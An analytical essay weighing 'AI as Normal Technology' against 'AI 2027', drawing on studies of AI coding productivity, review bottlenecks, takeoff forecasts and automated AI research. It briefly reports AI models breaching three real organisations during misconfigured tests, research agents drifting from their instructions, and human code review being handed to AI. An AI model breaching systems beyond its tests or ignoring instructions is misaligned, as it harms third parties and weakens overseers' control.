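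Revenue has since kept rising quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025. By August 2026 it was more than $40 billion, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Axios put it near $70 billion in September, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, but relied on unnamed sources. Even by the August figure, revenue doubled in about eight months.

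Use by firms grew more slowly. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, the share would take nearly five more years to reach half. The pace may well change, and a corner shop counts as much as a bank in this measure.

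Large companies have moved faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%.

Narayanan and Kapoor could take this as evidence that organisations have not yet adapted. But profits are an imperfect test, because competition can force firms to pass the gains on to customers. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in fields such as law, higher productivity can lead to an arms race. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many motions, each firm may use AI heavily without earning more or benefiting society.

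### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company where AI had an unusually good chance to succeed. The company sells software to other businesses, has several hundred engineers and sets no limit on their use of AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave the engineers twelve months to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests per engineer.

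The researchers tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Before the order, the average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026, the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as high, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

Some of this growth might have happened without AI. To account for that, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate, from this method, is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two other methods, which compare users only with developers who had not yet started, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. AI fairly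 clearly raised output, but the size of the gain is much less certain.

The order itself had little immediate effect. Developers produced about 12% more when they started using AI, and the gain then grew with time:

| Time since the developer started using AI | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.51 times |
| 6 months | 1.55 times |
| 9 months | 1.99 times |

This looks like people slowly learning to use a tool, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the gain barely changed between the third and sixth months and then rose sharply. For a developer who started in July 2025, the sharp rise came in early 2026, just after Anthropic released two much stronger coding models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of new models from that of growing experience, but their method could not do so. When they tested it on an imaginary model release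 in August 2025, they found an effect as large as for the real releases.

The researchers also checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but found that the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

AI helped much less with older code. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a change too small to distinguish from zero. This may help explain why experienced developers in METR's first trial, who worked on mature projects, were slower with AI. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

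### Who reviews the code?

The company's total pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by handing much of the reviewing to AI.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed automatically by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
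| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The review queue is the kind of bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but the company's response fits Alexander's argument better. The bottleneck existed partly because the company expected a person to check each change, and within months the company had relaxed that expectation. A bold firm can remove some barriers to diffusion by lowering its standards.

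It is hard to say whether the software got worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, this measure would not detect code that works today but that nobody understands well enough to repair in two years.

Other organisations show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and finds that human review tends to fall as signs of automation increase. Pull requests with traces of AI were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the difference, so a few very productive people probably account for it. Among those the study calls "fleet operators", the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% in early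 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% when the analysis follows the same active projects over time.

Only 17% of pull requests in that study had traces of AI, compared with about 90% at the company that He and colleagues observed. Some of the difference must come from measurement, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. But even in software, one enthusiastic company is a poor guide to adoption elsewhere.

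The same company also shows a problem with using revenue to measure adoption. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about twentyfold. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold, so AI spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The spending may still have been worthwhile, since $856 is much less than an engineer's monthly salary. But an economist looking only at Anthropic's revenue would have greatly overestimated how much more the developers produced.

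### From more code to more software

More steps remain between a merged pull request and a product that someone uses. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the effect of AI into those later steps. It combines the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools from 2022 to 2026. It matches each new user of a tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI when the new user started might have been using it privately.

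The table shows how much each kind of output grew among developers who had adopted all the tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
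| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Alexander's figures for Cursor and Microsoft belong in the top row, where AI has by far the largest effect and the numbers are the least informative.

The table slightly exaggerates how much of the gain disappears between commits and releases, because only the figure for commits includes agents that work on their own. Eastwood explains in the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose to about 2.4 times the earlier level, still a far larger increase than in releases.

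Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for the human effort of reviewing, testing and releasing it. A simplified version with a single stage, in which the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, looks like this:

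output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. With human effort fixed, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights produce a ceiling of this kind. The ceiling disappears if AI can also supply the effort, as *AI 2027* predicts.

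Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people use the additional software, tracking new applications in four marketplaces. From mid-2025, the number of new applications rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, rose more mildly in Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share of new applications did not attract even a modest number of users.

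The researchers suggest that the additional apps may be poor or that people may need more time to discover them, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations. A third possibility is that people have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the new ones were excellent. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use. AI's benefits could be larger there because developers don't have to compete for an audience.

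### Slow adoption, weak AI or a bottleneck?

The study by He and colleagues contains evidence for all three explanations. The gain took months to build up, which suggests slow adoption. AI helped little with old code, which suggests weak capability. Reviewers could not keep up, which is a bottleneck later in the process. Demirer and colleagues treat the bottleneck as the main explanation, but they also find that the effects of AI tools track the launches of major models, so capability matters too.

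Slow adoption, weak AI and regulation are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same figures. Suppose AI lets a team write a new feature in an hour, but the feature then waits a week for a manager's approval. If the manager could approve features daily but holds a weekly meeting out of habit, the cause is slow adoption. If the manager needs the week because the AI's code often contains subtle mistakes, the cause is weak AI. If a regulator requires the week, neither better AI nor better habits will shorten it. In each case, researchers would see much more code but hardly any more releases.

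Demirer told Eastwood that people have to do some of the later tasks simply because AI isn't good at them. Better models would remove the bottlenecks at those tasks, so the finding that releases lag behind code supports "AI as Normal Technology" only if the delay comes mostly from habits and rules that better models would leave in place.

A better test would compare people with different amounts of experience who use the same model in the same month. If newcomers quickly did as well as long-time users, learning could not explain much of the delay. Companies could also randomly give some teams a new model a few months before the rest. Neither study could do this, and He and colleagues did not know which model each developer was using.

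### Whose adoption matters?

Alexander thinks adoption by the average firm doesn't matter much. In *AI 2027*, the important users are the AI labs, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. He concedes that factories will take longer, because they need robots and new equipment, though he expects AI to help with that too.

In his most striking example, several news outlets reported on the day *AI 2027* came out that the Trump administration might have used AI to set its tariffs. The calculation made little sense, but it matched what four popular AI models recommended when people asked them for a tariff policy. The government denies that it used AI. If the story is true, one short session with a chatbot affected trade around the world, and this would not have shown up in any survey of firms or working hours. But the tariffs mattered because the president had the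 power to impose them, and an official could have produced an equally bad formula without AI.

The evidence on the military is thinner. In mid-2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, more than a year earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. The contracts show that the department will pay for AI, but they are little evidence that officers have changed how they plan or fight, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the slow part of adoption.

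Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with productivity and jobs across the economy, so adoption by the average firm matters a lot to their argument. An AI that only labs and generals use well would not change most lawyers' work. "AI as Normal Technology" also claims that AI's benefits and risks arise when it is deployed, not when it is developed. But a model can do harm before it is deployed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models, including an internal one, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

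Alexander's case is strongest for the labs, because regulators hardly restrict them and their employees are very good at using AI. The company that He and colleagues studied had some of the same advantages, including willing engineers and an unlimited supply of AI tools. Its developers still needed about nine months to double their output, though they may have spent some of that time waiting for better models. A lab would probably be quicker, since it gets the best models first. Nine months is short compared with the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but in the *AI 2027* scenario it is about as long as OpenBrain takes to get from a superhuman coder to AI that surpasses people at everything.

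## Can automated AI research make slow adoption irrelevant?

The two accounts disagree most about what happens after an AI company automates its own research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's superhuman coder speeds up research, which produces AI that is also better than people at deciding what to research, so progress speeds up again. The resulting AI surpasses people at everything and helps remove the barriers to its use elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this and still reject the last step. The evidence so far is mainly about the earlier steps. By late 2026, AI was doing much of the engineering in AI research, but it was much less clear that it could choose good research or that it was making labs progress much faster.

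### From fast coding to faster research

In *Takeoff Forecast*, another supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate the AI R&D progress multiplier by asking how many weeks of research without any post-2024 AI would equal one week with such AI. They use a multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder, which means a year's research takes about ten weeks. In the timelines forecast, Jurkovic used 5.5, which would shorten the year to about nine and a half weeks, and Lifland used 8.5, which would shorten it to about six.

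The multiplier applies only to software, the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to growth in computing power, which a superhuman coder doesn't speed up. With a multiplier of 5, overall progress would therefore be about three times as fast.

AI 2027 estimates that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast. Research would speed up only about fivefold, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to interpret the results and choose the next experiment. Most of that fivefold gain would come from using scarce computing power better, which the lab can do once coding takes very little time.

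| Effect of plentiful coding | Guessed change in research speed |
|---|---|
| The lab can put all its computing power behind its most important project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Teams find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| AI catches bugs and stops failed experiments early | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Each experiment tests more at once | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Identical AI copies share blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

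The product of these guesses is 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 5. Their caution was reasonable, because the same method gave a multiplier of 417 for an AI that could do all of AI research. They thought that was too high, so they used surveys instead and settled on 25.

That lower figure depends heavily on how much a shortage of computing power would slow research. If every researcher worked 30 times as fast, each would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that research would then go about seven times as fast. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers had given a median answer that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them to 60% of their normal pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because research at leading labs needs more computing power. The change was reasonable, but they had no data from leading labs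 to support it, and with the 60% figure the speed-up at this step would have been about 14 times instead of seven.

### Why the multiplier has to keep rising

To forecast the takeoff, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next with no increase in computing power, then divide that time by a multiplier that rises along the way. The table gives their central estimates, assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027.

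| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human research time to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does all AI research as well as the best person, but faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better at AI research than any person | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
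| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The human research times add up to 118 years. If the multiplier stayed at 5, that research would take almost 24 years. It fits into about one year only because each milestone raises the multiplier. A lab could therefore build a superhuman coder on schedule and still be decades from superintelligence, unless its AI also became better at choosing experiments or the lab got much more computing power.

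The step from coder to researcher is therefore crucial. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, and a 30% chance that the gap is a scientific problem, which human researchers would need about 2 to 15 years to solve. For instance, AI might need a new way to learn from fewer examples, or from tasks that are hard to grade.

The forecast's estimates for the later steps are even less certain. The 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million years of human research, and the interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The forecast explains how a takeoff could happen in a year, but gives little reason to be confident that one will.

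### Limits outside the AI system

Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to play a gradually larger role in AI development, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but points out that continuous progress can still be very fast. So the two sides disagree about how fast the change will be.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more research always produces more new ideas. They point to a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. An AI company might avoid this by assigning some of its agents to unfashionable ideas. But if the agents are copies of one model, they may all overlook the same things.

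"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. This is its main objection, and it applies however fast research goes. An AI system in a lab may become far more intelligent without gaining access to a hospital's patients, permission to treat them or knowledge of how they respond.

Suppose a new medicine takes four years of laboratory research and six years of trials. If AI makes the laboratory research 25 times as fast, those four years shrink to two months. The trials still take six years, so the whole process is only 1.6 times as fast. Better AI might also suggest medicines that fail less often, and regulators might allow more trials at once. Patients would then get more new medicines each year, but they would still wait six years for the first one.

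The AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence would weaken some of these limits too, because a lab could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. This is a reasonable answer where the barrier is a rule or a habit, since a very capable AI might persuade people to change it. It is much less convincing where people have to wait for something to happen, such as a side effect that appears after several years. Many delays combine both kinds of barrier. The six years of trials, for example, include both paperwork and time watching patients.

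The two arguments therefore differ on how AI gets from excelling at AI research to being effective in the rest of the world. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect general abilities to improve along with research abilities, so they don't treat this step as a separate obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor think it requires experience, permission and cooperation that no amount of lab research can supply.

"AI as Normal Technology" claims that AI's effects would be slow even if its methods improved arbitrarily fast. But Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. If limits outside the lab set the pace, self-improvement inside it should make little difference. The concession suggests that they consider those limits strong against the AI they expect, but are less sure the limits would hold against far more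 capable AI.

### Can agents do open-ended research?

The takeoff forecast distinguishes carrying out experiments from choosing them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents could do both. They used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables have changed in character. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the answers.

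Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. It could use the web, delegate work to other agents and ask AI reviewers for comments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6 and the paper on changing data 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

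The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This was better than the researchers' collaborators had predicted. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about errors had expected the agents to hit some they couldn't resolve. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

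The agents failed at what came next:

- They misjudged what a publishable result requires, and rejected promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, instead of redesigning the research.
- They made small corrections but never abandoned a failing approach and started again.
- They used their resources poorly. Both spent less than half of their model budget, even though their own AI reviewer had never accepted a draft.
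- They gradually stopped following instructions. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on changing data using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found a realistic dataset but otherwise failed in similar ways, with experiments that were too small and no original contribution. It also had the opposite budget problem, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. The repeat makes it less likely that the failures came from one model or its harness.

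Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan helped lead the study, and the team acknowledges that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. To let others check its judgement, the team released the reviews and most of the agents' work, but withheld the material for one paper that was still unpublished.

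These results fit Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, since they expect agents to be able to do the engineering but not the research at roughly the time of the superhuman coder or shortly before it. The failures are evidence about the next step, from coder to researcher, which they expect to take about four months. That looks optimistic when agents can't tell when to abandon an idea, but the experiment can't show how quickly new models will improve.

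A lab might also make a lot of progress without open-ended research. Much of AI development consists of improving a number that a computer can check, such as the time needed to train a model. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development is like this, but they list several projects in which agents beat human baselines on such tasks.

Even in AI research, the easy gains may run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that can pick only the lower apples on a tree. METR tested agents on a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, starting from a version that people had already improved many times. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each agent could spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. By METR's very uncertain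 estimate, each 1% gain in speed had previously taken about $2,500 of human labour.

### Share of work and gain in speed

AI companies' own figures suggest that automation is advancing quickly. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, according to Anthropic, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

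Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages. The company also says it used its own models to rate the work. No outsider has checked the result, and a model might rate its own contribution too generously.

In the same month, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* reported no sustained twofold acceleration. This doesn't contradict the rise from 1% to 26%, because the share of work that AI does is different from the speed that a lab gains. If AI takes over a share s of the working time and does that part k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

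1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a faster part speeds up a whole system. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 26 days of that work instantly. The project still takes 74 days, so it is only 1.35 times as fast.

| Share of working time AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
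| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

Anthropic's actual gain could be higher or lower than the figure in the first row. Claude also saves time on work it doesn't lead, but people have to spend time supervising it. A lab can also move staff to the slow steps. Still, the table shows why research could speed up suddenly after a long period of automation with little visible effect, since raising the automated share of the work from 80% to 90% adds more speed than raising it from zero to 50%.

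The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became Anthropic's bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. The software company that set out to double its output had the same problem and let AI do much of the reviewing. A lab could also let AI review code, but handing over the choice of experiments would be harder if its agents judge research as badly as the ones Kirgis and colleagues tested.

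OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in use. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise since late July began when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. That researchers are willing to use so much computing power suggests they find the agents useful, but spending does not measure research output.

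Staff surveys are one way to measure directly how much AI speeds up research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommends that Anthropic survey more employees, change how it frames the questions and offer more precise answer options. It also calls for other kinds of evidence that could give earlier warning. Until labs provide that evidence, outsiders can be fairly confident that AI's share of the work is rising, but not that research is speeding up by any particular amount.

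### Is the feedback strong enough?

Because of diminishing returns, AI could speed up research without causing a takeoff. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how strong the feedback must be for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more human researchers or computing power.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a lab needs to reach a given level of AI capability. It has roughly tripled each year, and the researchers estimate that research effort has tripled too. They infer that effort has to grow about as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. One point on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to about 15% more efficiency, so each point AI gains must make research at least 15% more productive, or progress will slow.

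The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. The researchers assume that AI gave engineers no speed-up then, and use the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff later reported. That works out at 9% per point:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. With Kokotajlo's twofold estimate, the gain would be about 4% per point. The speed-up would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

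But the threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, including one of tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that figure is used and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a true fourfold speed-up would exceed it. Two members of the group, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

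The feedback also appears to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. This is some evidence that AI is improving at choosing research, though Anthropic was testing its own model, and picking the better of two options is easier than managing a project for six days. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. An average over the period since February 2025 may therefore understate the feedback in late 2026.

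A strong feedback loop in AI research could still stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI improves that process until it needs no computing power, training becomes only twice as efficient. Progress then slows until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt.

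The researchers also consider an acceleration that stays narrow. AI might become ever better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at coding and mathematics, because a computer can check the results, but improve much more slowly at work that depends on scarce data or human judgement. Then the first half of *AI 2027* could come true while the economy changed at the pace Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But they point out that narrow progress could spread. A system that only optimises algorithms might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it in many kinds of work. Scott Alexander's reply to the argument about self-driving cars depends on such a discovery.

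Slow adoption can also hold back the lab itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff needs no additional computing power for training. But if better algorithms turn out to need much larger training runs or experiments, the lab has to buy more chips with revenue from customers or money from investors who expect such revenue. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even minor obstacles to deployment would then slow further progress. The lab would also need data centres for the chips, and local opposition in the United States led companies to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
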